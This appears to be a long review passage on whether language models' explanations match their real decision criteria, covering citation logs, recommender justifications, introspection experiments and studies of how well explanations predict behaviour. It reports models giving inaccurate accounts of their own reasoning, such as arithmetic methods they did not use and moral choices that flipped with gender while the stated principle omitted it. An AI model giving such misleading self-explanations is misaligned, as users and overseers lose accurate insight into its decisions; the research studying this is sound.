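GPT-4o looks best here, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs to show little more than the pages the model cited. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages that were missing from its log. According to the logs, the models also did no search in 15.6% of answers, despite being in search mode.

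The researchers see the gap as exploitation of publishers, whose work the models use without credit. That may overstate it, because they assume that the model used every page in the search log, and a page can be in the log without contributing to the answer. The gap also matters to readers trying to understand an answer, because they can't tell which pages the model passed over and so can't check a claim that the cited one was the best.

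Such figures also date quickly and should not be read as lasting traits of a company. In Chen and Koudas's 2026 collection, only 15.6% of Gemini's answers had no citation, compared with 95.8% of Perplexity's. The questions and models had changed since Strauss and colleagues' study, which also counted numbered references, whereas Chen and Koudas counted only links in the answer.

### Transparency and justification

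In recommender systems, the language model may have had no part in selecting the item. Researchers in this field have long distinguished between transparency, which means telling the user how the system chose the item, and justification, which means telling the user why the item may suit them, regardless of why the system showed it.

Suppose a streaming service suggests a film because people with similar viewing histories watched it, and the message underneath reads "A slow-burning thriller with an actor you like". Both details may be true and helpful even though neither affected the ranking. That kind of message is mostly what a viewer needs when deciding what to watch tonight, and the viewer can check it by watching the trailer. But a viewer who wants fewer thrillers, or suspects that the service is promoting its own productions, needs to know how the system chooses films. If the message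 instead read "Recommended because you like thrillers", it would be misleading, because it would present a reason to watch the film as the cause of the recommendation.

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes explanations written for users from those meant to help people analyse and debug the recommender. Justifications should still be true of the item and relevant to the person. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) points out that an explanation can get every fact about an item right and still praise features the user doesn't care about. It also criticises researchers for treating factual correctness as if it were faithfulness.

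Some systems meet neither standard. *FIRE* (2025) objects to using customers' reviews as model explanations, since a review describes a customer's experience of the item, not why the system recommended it. One system it examined explained a recommendation with "this is a great movie".

### Guessing another model's reasons

A lender might want a language model to explain the decisions of its credit-scoring program. Geng, Liu and colleagues tested how well this works (*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, 2026). They trained two conventional programs, a logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), to predict loan defaults from 24 features, such as income and credit score. For each loan, they calculated how much every feature had contributed to the prediction, using the regression's weights and, for XGBoost, SHAP, a standard method that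 divides a prediction among the features.

Three language models that were given the correct ranking of features and told to reproduce it made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". This shows that the models can copy a ranking, which is useful if the ranking they are given is correct.

The researchers then withheld the ranking. The language models saw the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, and had to name the four features that had contributed most to that prediction. The table shows the average share they got right. Picking four of the 24 features at random would get 16.7% right on average.

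| Language model | Regression | Regression, after two examples | XGBoost | XGBoost, after two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Without examples, Claude and Gemini did worse than chance on the regression. They were evidently choosing features by a different rule from the program's. Geng and colleagues think the models relied on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. Two worked examples helped, most clearly with the regression.

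The scoring was strict enough that a model got no credit for naming the loan's grade when the correct feature was its sub-grade, although the two carry much the same information. None of these language models is current. Newer ones may guess better, but they would still be guessing, because the program's weights weren't in the input. A rejected applicant who received such an explanation could spend a year improving something that had made little difference to the decision.

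### Testing the cited features on another system

*Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (Cao, Dombe and colleagues, 2026) studied recommendations to buy groceries again. For each customer and product, a language model read a card with 28 facts, such as how often and how recently the customer had bought the product. The model estimated how likely another purchase was, cited the three facts that mattered most and wrote a short explanation for the customer.

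The researchers, who work at Walmart, then tested the cited facts on separate ranking programs trained on past purchases. They replaced the three facts with typical values and measured how much worse the program became at ranking what customers went on to buy:

masking gap = ranking quality with the real facts − ranking quality with the three facts masked.

The ranking-quality score has a maximum of 1 and is higher when the purchased items are nearer the top. For the tree-based program's top five items, masking GPT-4o's chosen facts on data from the grocery service Instacart lowered the score by 0.046, while masking the facts that SHAP identified lowered it by 0.039. On Walmart's own data, the score fell by 0.059 with GPT-4o's facts masked and by 0.126 with SHAP's masked. On a third dataset, masking GPT-4o's facts slightly improved the ranking, while masking SHAP's lowered the score by 0.084.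 With only 100 customers per dataset, small differences could be due to chance, but GPT-4o's choices were clearly less dependable than SHAP's.

This test shows whether the cited facts help another program predict purchases, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether those facts influenced GPT-4o's own estimate. To find that out, an experimenter would have to mask the facts on the card and ask GPT-4o again.

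In the Instacart explanations, 99.6% of the numbers matched the card, so a message such as "You usually buy this every 10 to 12 days, and it has been 12 days" would probably be accurate, and the customer could act on it. It would be a good justification even if the ranking program had listed the product because it was popular with everyone.

### Explanations that people prefer

People don't necessarily prefer the explanations that describe the system. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) used a film recommender that finds its suggestions by following links between films. For instance, it might go from *Interstellar*, which the user has watched, to the category "drama film" and then to *Dark Water*. The path explains how the system reached the film.

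In total, 216 people rated five kinds of explanation that a language model wrote from prompts containing different information. Only one kind drew on the path, and it got the lowest average rating, 3.12 out of 5. The kind with the highest rating, 3.63, came from a prompt that contained neither the path nor the user's viewing history and only asked the model to make the system more transparent to a layperson. Without this information, the model invented viewing histories and favourite genres.

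Length may account for some of this, because the path explanations averaged a single sentence and people tended to rate longer explanations higher. The differences among the other four kinds were small. The recommendations came from an existing dataset, so the raters were less likely to notice an invented preference than the real user would have been.

It is still worrying that people rated explanations as making the system more transparent when the prompt had asked for transparency, even though none of those prompts contained any information about the system. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings could end up with ones that describe its system inaccurately.

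### What operators must disclose

The operator of a recommender can see every stage, so it can disclose information that the language model can't access. Article 27 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms that use recommenders to disclose some of this information. Their terms and conditions must set out the recommender's main parameters in plain language, along with any options users have to change them. According to the article's text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the parameters must include the most significant criteria for what a user sees. Platforms must also disclose the parameters' relative importance (Verfassungsblog, 2023). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, these rules mainly protect consumers, while separate EU rules on rankings protect businesses that sell through platforms.

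Such a statement describes the system in general. A shop might disclose that it ranks products by past purchases, price and popularity, in that order of importance. This wouldn't tell a customer why a particular pair of headphones came first, because a criterion that matters most overall can contribute little to one result. A model's account does address the headphones, but the model may know nothing about how the shop ranked them. The shop's statement is also a public commitment that a regulator can compare with the system itself.

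Article 27 covers online platforms, and an AI search product might not count as one. Strauss and colleagues propose a standard record of the queries, pages retrieved and sources cited for each answer. This would be closer to what users need than a statement in the terms and conditions, because it would show what happened in the case they are asking about. It would work only if operators logged every page, which OpenAI apparently didn't do in 2025. Even a complete record wouldn't show why the model cited one page on the shortlist and not another, so users would still have to rely on the model's explanation.

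## Can a model know its own criteria?

A language model could describe its criteria correctly without any special knowledge of itself. It could infer what a sensible chooser would care about and report that, as could an outsider who had never seen it choose. Such a report would be right only when the model's criteria were ordinary, which is how Nisbett and Wilson thought people's explanations worked. Alternatively, the report might draw on the same internal information as the choice, and the model could then correctly report criteria that nobody would guess.

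Philosophers call direct knowledge of one's own mental states privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. A hungry person knows directly that they are hungry, while everyone else has to infer it from the person's face, words or bodily measurements.

A model's correct report about itself is not enough to show that it has privileged access to its own states. Comșa and Shanahan found that a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, after writing a sentence. But as *In-Context Neurofeedback* points out, a different model can infer the temperature just as accurately from the same prompt and sentence.

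Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar problem in an experiment where Llama-3.1-8B had learned to predict labels computed from its own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well as the model. When the labels had no connection with the meaning of the text, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the most common label.

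### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a model's explanation that does not match its computation. The researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel processes to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92. The other works out that the last digit is 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

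Claude explains arithmetic using the method children learn at school. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to give this explanation by imitating ones people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic itself without such examples, so it developed its own method. Nothing in that training would have made the explanation match the method Claude uses.

The company says its tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it can't completely rule out that Claude also did some carrying. Claude may also have taken the question as a request to show why 95 is right. Its explanations do sometimes match its computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, the tracing showed that it had computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step.

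Addition has a standard explanation that a model can copy. Most people could also list what matters in a condo or a washing machine, so a model that gives the usual list may be copying too. To find out whether a model can do more than copy, researchers have to give it preferences that nobody could guess.

### Preferences taught only through choices

In one of two earlier studies that led up to this experiment, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model did this more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But a model could predict its answer by working it out internally, without any access to why it gives that answer. The survey also describes a test in which a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical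 matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. It calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of particular behaviour, such as risky choices. When asked how they chose between lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, although none of the examples contained that description. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a follow-up in which training could only add a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity. The model still described itself correctly, so a single change had affected both its choices and its self-description. This is some evidence that the two share a source, but "risk-seeking" is a very general description, and the added numbers might just have made the model more likely to talk about risk.

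Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested much more detailed reports. They used two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and invented preferences for 100 characters, most of them from fiction or legend. Each character made one kind of choice. Macbeth bought condos, for example, and Thor bought refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers drew a weight for each attribute at random from −100 to +100. The character always chose the option with the higher score,

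score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled to allow for the different units.

Suppose Macbeth is choosing between condos A and B. The numbers below are illustrative, and each attribute is scored from 0 to 1. The last column is the weight multiplied by the difference between the condos' scores.

| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Condo B | A minus B | Effect on the choice |
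|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −40 | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −20 |
| Ceiling height | +70 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −14 |
| Walkability | +20 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 | +10 |
| Natural light | −90 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | +45 |
| Quiet | +50 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −5 |
| **Total** | | | | | **+16** |

Macbeth chooses condo A, mainly because it is darker. An outsider asked to explain the choice would probably say that A is larger and in a more walkable neighbourhood. Walkability did help a little, but this Macbeth dislikes large condos, so A's size counted against it.

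The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in all. The training examples showed the two options and which one the character would choose, but never the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights behind them with a logistic regression, the method Freedman and Toni used for their paired profiles. The models had learned the preferences well, since the estimated weights correlated with the ones the researchers had drawn at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

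In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models a pair of options and asked them to rate, from −100 to 100, how heavily they had weighted each of the five attributes. They told the models not to report the choice itself, so a model could not work out the weights from its earlier choices. The researchers averaged the answers to ten such questions for each character and compared these reported weights with the revealed ones.

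The correlation between the trained models' reports and their revealed weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. As a control, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the preferences. Their answers barely correlated with the trained models' revealed weights (0.10 and −0.01). So the trained models' reports can't have come from general ideas about what people want in a condo. Such ideas would be wrong about this Macbeth, and they would be of little help across 100 characters with random preferences, because they would fit only some of them.

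A correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the revealed ones. The models' reports evidently contained some information about the weights, but a user who relied on a single reported weight could easily be misled. The true agreement may be somewhat better, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, and errors in the estimates tend to lower the correlation.

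Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models examined their own internal states. Training a model to choose as Macbeth would may also have trained it to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly. Singh and colleagues likewise accept that the experiment has strong controls against guessing, but note that the reports may reflect stored knowledge rather than monitoring of the choice as it happens. They reserve the word "introspection" for a model that represents its own internal states as such. That distinction matters more for theories of machine self-awareness than for someone choosing a condo, who would be well served by stored knowledge as long as it was correct.

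### Training models to report more accurately

Plunkett and colleagues next trained each model on example reports giving the true weights for 50 of the characters and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. They also tested each model on 100 new characters whose preferences they had never taught it. For these, the model had to rely on its own ideas about preferences, such as what cereal Jean Valjean would like, and the researchers estimated its weights from 100 choices per character. The table gives the correlations between reported and revealed weights.

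| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Taught preferences, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Taught preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Taught preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untaught preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untaught preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

After training, the models did almost as well as people. The best human result the researchers cite is a correlation of about 0.80, from Morris and colleagues' study of choices between homes and between films.

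The results for untaught preferences are the most relevant to ordinary use, because shopping assistants aren't taught their preferences one character at a time. These results are also the hardest to interpret. In the main experiment, the weights were random, so a model couldn't guess them. With untaught preferences, a model could use a general idea of what Jean Valjean would want both to choose a cereal and to report its weights, and an outsider might have the same idea. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how to use the scale. A model asked how heavily it weighted noise could answer 80 because noise mattered a lot or −80 because noise counted against an option, and examples of correct answers would show it which was wanted.

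In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to report the effect of a hint. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a suggestion such as "Hint: A", and ran each question again without the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be. On new questions, the copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen's answers, got both right 58.1% of the time.

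Without this training, Qwen got 8.9% right. It predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint changed about half of the answers. This resembles the omissions in the hint experiments on chains of thought, but here the researchers asked about the hint directly, so the model could not have left it out just to be brief.

The copy's advantage over Llama suggests that it used internal information that Llama didn't have. Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that more than one model can have such information. They trained several models to describe what activates particular internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. The older Llama-3-8B did this as well as Llama-3.1-8B, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse on most measures. Having internals similar to those of the model being explained seems to help.

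### Accurate reports and their causes

A report can be accurate without being caused by the thing it describes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore call a report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process that produced the behaviour. (Jacovi and Goldberg, by contrast, include the process in their definition of faithfulness.) If training left one trace in a model that guides Macbeth's choices and a separate one that guides reports about Macbeth, the reports could be accurate but wouldn't be grounded.

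The researchers repeated the experiment with characters on Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Before any training, every model except the smallest gave reports that matched its choices better than chance. They think the same common sense guided both the reports and the choices. Training then replaced the common-sense preferences with random ones. Models of every size learned to choose by the new preferences, and the weights inferred from their choices had correlations of about 0.9 with the intended weights. Only the largest model began to report its new preferences.

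Even the largest model's reports took a long time to match its choices. The researchers tuned its training further and saved copies of the model along the way. At step 1,000, its choices already followed the taught preferences well (0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). By step 3,000, its choices had improved only a little, to 0.92, while the match between reports and choices had risen to 0.83. The training included no examples of reports.

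Google's Gemma-4 models did not show this delay. Their accurate reports either developed along with the choices or never developed at all, and strong results appeared only in the 31-billion-parameter model. The large Qwen model's early reports were also much better when the researchers let its saved copies reason in writing before reporting, although they tried this on only one training run.

Still, the copy from step 1,000 chose according to one set of preferences and reported another, and its choices alone would not have revealed the mismatch. Developers often retrain their models, and if retraining changes a model's criteria, its description of them could lag behind.

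The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative scores, which is worse than guessing. They tended to report a low weight where their choices revealed a high one, and vice versa. The researchers can't fully explain this, but they suspect it has to do with where in the model training stores the preferences.

When the researchers removed the effects of training layer by layer, they found that the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the copy that reported accurately. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter model, which normally reported badly, and its reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, the reports stayed unrelated to the choices or tended to contradict them. A plausible explanation is that the parts of the model that put information into words can use a preference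 only if it is stored early enough.

### Looking for a shared cause

If a report is grounded, choosing and reporting should depend on many of the same components. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues taught new characters to the copies from step 1,000 and step 3,000, using small sets of added weights called adapters. They trained 32 pairs of adapters, each pair on the same character and the same data. The adapters on the later copy reported accurately, and those on the earlier copy did not. The researchers scored how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two lists of scores:

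similarity = (c · r) / (|c| |r|),

where c is the list for choosing and r is the list for reporting. The result is 1 if the two tasks rely on the same parts in the same proportions, and 0 if there is no overall relation between the lists.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other task. To recover the same share of an adapter's effect, they needed 8 to 12 times as many parts in the inaccurate reporters as in the accurate ones.

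People can apply this method without understanding the report or knowing the true preferences. But it can't yet be used to judge a single model, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Atkinson and colleagues also say that a low score is not strong evidence against a report. A model that reports accurately but scores low might be what they call a correct confabulator, whose reports are true but have a separate cause.

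The higher similarity could also be a result of longer training in general, because every accurate reporter was built on the later copy and every inaccurate one on the earlier copy. A better test compares characters within one copy, and the researchers ran it on the copy from step 1,000, which reported some characters' preferences much more accurately than others'. Similarity was higher for the characters it reported well, but the correlation was only 0.20, with an interval that barely excluded zero. The evidence for a shared cause is therefore suggestive, and it comes from one model family.

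Training directly on accurate reports could make the problem harder to see. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report simple internal quantities, such as the activity of a single artificial neuron at a particular word. The models did well on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports for neurons in the later layers were mostly unrelated to the new value. The model had apparently learned to predict the neuron's usual activity from other information instead of reading it.

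They call this causal bypass, and they greatly reduced it by replacing the neuron's value with a random one during training and rewarding the model for reporting the replacement. The model also got better at reporting natural values, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text, but the skill did not carry over to neurons or layers left out of the training.

A preference about condos is far more complicated than the activity of one neuron, and researchers can't overwrite it as cleanly. Plunkett and colleagues' random weights also leave less room for a shortcut, because the question doesn't reveal them. But their training rewarded only correct answers, so it can't have taught the models to prefer a grounded report to one that is correct but not grounded. The difference would show if something changed a model's choices but not its reports.

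### General principles and particular choices

Users can also ask a model about its general principles. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, and revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people choose. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and then set concrete choices that involved the same principles. For each question, they measured

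deviation = |P(principle followed in the concrete choices) − P(principle endorsed in general)|.

The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, although it took sides in the concrete cases.

In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. When told it was Peter, it chose a very attractive woman over a woman of average appearance who earned more. When told it was Kate and given the same choice between two men, it picked the one who earned more. It explained that Kate might value compatibility and long-term stability. Only the names and genders had changed, but the explanation did not mention gender.

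The omission is real, but it is less clear that GPT-4.1 contradicted its general answer, because the question was about what people prioritise and GPT-4.1 then chose for two fictional characters. GPT-4.1 also accepted sacrificing one life to save five, but would not steer a car into two people to save five. This was treated as a deviation too, but someone could hold both views consistently. A high deviation therefore doesn't always mean that a model has misreported its principles.

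The gap between the values models state and the values their choices reveal also depends on how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Usually, a model asked to compare two values has to pick one. When the researchers also let it answer "depends" or "equal preference" and left those answers out of the stated ranking, the correlation between the stated and revealed rankings for Llama-3.1-405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

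Many of the forced answers evidently did not express a real preference. When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, many models chose them so often that too few decisions remained for a useful ranking, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. In some of these cases, the model may have no settled criterion to report. If so, a confident statement that it values privacy over creativity would overstate its preference, even if it happened to choose privacy next time.

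Reminding a model of its principles doesn't reliably make its choices match them. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. A few models became more consistent with their rankings, but many became less consistent, including all the Claude models.

### From condos to ordinary recommendations

In the experiments with characters, the question lists the five attributes and the model gives a number for each, so it can't leave one out. When a user asks an assistant why it recommended an article, the assistant has to decide which factors to mention, and the omissions in hiring, loan and judging tests happened at that stage. A model might correctly report how much weight it gives to a publisher's name if asked, yet never mention it unprompted. Plunkett and colleagues similarly say that they tested what models can report, whereas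 studies of chains of thought test what models report spontaneously.

An accurate list of weights also doesn't explain a particular choice by itself, because the effect of each weight depends on how much the options differ on that criterion. A user would have to multiply each weight by that difference or trust the model to do it.

The taught preferences were also unusually tidy. A fixed formula counted each attribute separately, and each set of preferences belonged to a named character. A real assistant may care about price only when the reviews are mediocre, which a single number per attribute can't express. Its preference for certain publishers also isn't attached to a name like Macbeth that might help it recall the right information. The main results come from two OpenAI models, the Qwen3 family and a smaller check on Gemma-4, so they may not hold for other models.

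Common sense alone may let a model give a roughly correct report of its ordinary criteria. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had twenty leading models choose tasks that they then had to perform, and found that all had similar preferences. If models mostly share preferences, one model could describe another's fairly well by describing its own. Such descriptions would help users in most cases, but would miss the unusual preferences that users would most want to know about.

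Song and colleagues' small models, for example, learned to favour websites with invented shop names such as Kelto. As with Macbeth's weights, they learned this preference only from examples of choices. A large model might be able to report such a preference if asked directly how much the shop's name mattered. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiments, though, the small Qwen models learned their preferences just as well as the large one but never learned to report them.

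## Can a user predict a model's next choice from its explanation?

Someone who asks an assistant why it recommended an article often wants to know what it will recommend next time, or what would have led it to recommend something else. An explanation could help with that even if it left out a factor, as many did in the hiring and loan tests, or slightly misstated how much each factor mattered.

### How much explanations help

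Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured how much a model's explanation helps a second model, the predictor, guess the first model's judgement of a similar case. They compared guesses made with and without the explanation for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using five models as predictors. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets describe people, and the model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

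The researchers call their score normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The denominator is the most that accuracy could have improved. If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they add 6 of a possible 20 points, so the score is 30%. A rise from 50% to 56% also adds 6 points, but out of a possible 50, so the score is 12%. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

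On average, every model's explanations helped predictors guess its judgements. Predictors guessed GPT-5.2's judgements correctly 72.5% of the time without its explanations and 82.1% with them, which gives a score of 35%. Scores ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. The smallest models scored lowest, but above a modest size, larger models did not reliably score higher. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34%.

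In one pair of cases, the first described a woman in her thirties with a degree who had recently started a low-paid, entry-level sales job. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged that she would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Claude pointed to her low pay and junior position given her age and education. In the second case, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. A reader of these explanations would expect GPT-5.2 to change its answer and Claude to keep it, and that is what happened. All five predictors guessed both answers correctly from each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

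Results for individual subjects varied widely around the average. Explanations closed 43% of the gap for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where all four Gemma models' explanations made the guesses worse. A model's stated confidence partly indicated how useful its explanation would be. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised the accuracy of guesses by 17 points when it reported high confidence in its judgement and by 9 points when it reported medium confidence.

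### Explanations that misled every predictor

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. The rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2. The label is too harsh for some of them, because the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation or the model might have answered differently on another run.

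One of the moral dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. A car with failed brakes can go straight into a barrier, killing the four men inside the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, and explained the first by citing a principle against actively causing harm. Neither explanation mentioned gender. The researchers ran each version once, so either reversal could be chance, but neither stated principle gave readers a reason to expect it.

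Such omissions were not typical of the misleading explanations. When models judged whether someone had a high income, changes to the person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changes to race, sex or age did not. The researchers think models mostly have trouble explaining how they use the most relevant facts.

### Can an explanation help without being true?

An explanation might improve predictions without describing what caused the choice. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations do this by highlighting sensible words whenever its answer is right.

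A similar effect may account for some of the gain here. Predictors tended to expect too much change. When a model judged both cases the same way, the three open predictors wrongly expected a different judgement 30% to 39% of the time without the explanation, and 15% to 20% with it. Any persuasive defence of the first judgement might have helped, just by making that judgement look firmer. The other two predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, made this mistake less often without explanations. Explanations added about 5 points to their accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the open predictors, and closed about 23% of the gap instead of a third.

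Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would work as well as a model's own. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same case. The table shows the share of the gap that each kind of explanation closed, averaged over three models from each family.

| Model being predicted | Its own explanation | An outside model's explanation | Difference (points) |
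|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

The models' own explanations were better than outsiders' in every family, by more than chance would explain. This suggests that they contain some information that an outsider lacks. But the outsiders' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the model describing itself.

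That doesn't mean most of the benefit is spurious. Models' similar choices of tasks suggest that they largely share criteria. If they do, an outside model's explanation of its own judgement could be roughly true of both models. The comparison doesn't show whether the explanation helped because it was roughly true or because it was persuasive. A stricter control would give the predictors a persuasive explanation that supports the same judgement but cites factors known to have had no effect on it.

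The small advantage of a model's own explanation is better evidence of self-knowledge, though the cause of that advantage is uncertain. In a summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that a model may introspect on its reasoning or have learned facts about its own behaviour during training.

### How well people predict

All of those predictors were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with 28 human volunteers. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question that required some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They then guessed how GPT-4 would answer a related question, first without seeing its explanation and later with it.

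With the explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct guesses out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The result also depended on how the researchers produced the related question. Sometimes a language model wrote it, and sometimes the researchers made a specific kind of change, such as adding background facts or replacing "some" with "most". The table shows the volunteers' accuracy on 100 questions of each kind.

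| Related question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Quantity word changed | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Explanations gave no benefit on questions written by language models, but they gave a gain of 6 points on questions made by adding background facts. These results are uncertain because there were so few questions of each kind, but they show that a statement such as "explanations help people predict the model" is incomplete without a description of the test cases.

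Judging from the volunteers' notes, people tended to predict the model's answer correctly when the explanation stated a rule that they could apply directly to the new question. They struggled when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. Vivid details sometimes misled them. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer reasoned that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger too. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a detail that was persuasive but didn't reveal what GPT-4 would answer.

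Hong and Roth also had two language models make the guesses. Explanations improved the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. The models could decline to guess, so some of that gain may have come from guessing more often. On the questions people also answered, a language model's guesses matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Scores based on language models may therefore overstate how much explanations help people, although a larger human study of newer models might find a bigger effect.

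### Asking what would have changed the choice

A user can ask the model what would have led it to decide differently, rather than guess. Researchers call the answer a self-generated counterfactual. Suppose a model judges that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and adds that it would have judged the risk low if the pressure had been 110. If the model would still judge the risk high at 110, its statement is false. If it would already have judged the risk low at 130, the statement is true but greatly exaggerates the change needed.

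Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found a way to measure both kinds of error. They built three simplified datasets about incomes, house prices and heart disease, each containing every possible combination of two to four features. They ran each model on all the combinations, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They could then calculate how far a successful edit overshot:

overshoot = distance from the original to the model's edit − distance from the original to the nearest case with the other answer.

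Distances run from 0 to 1, where 1 separates the two most different cases in the dataset.

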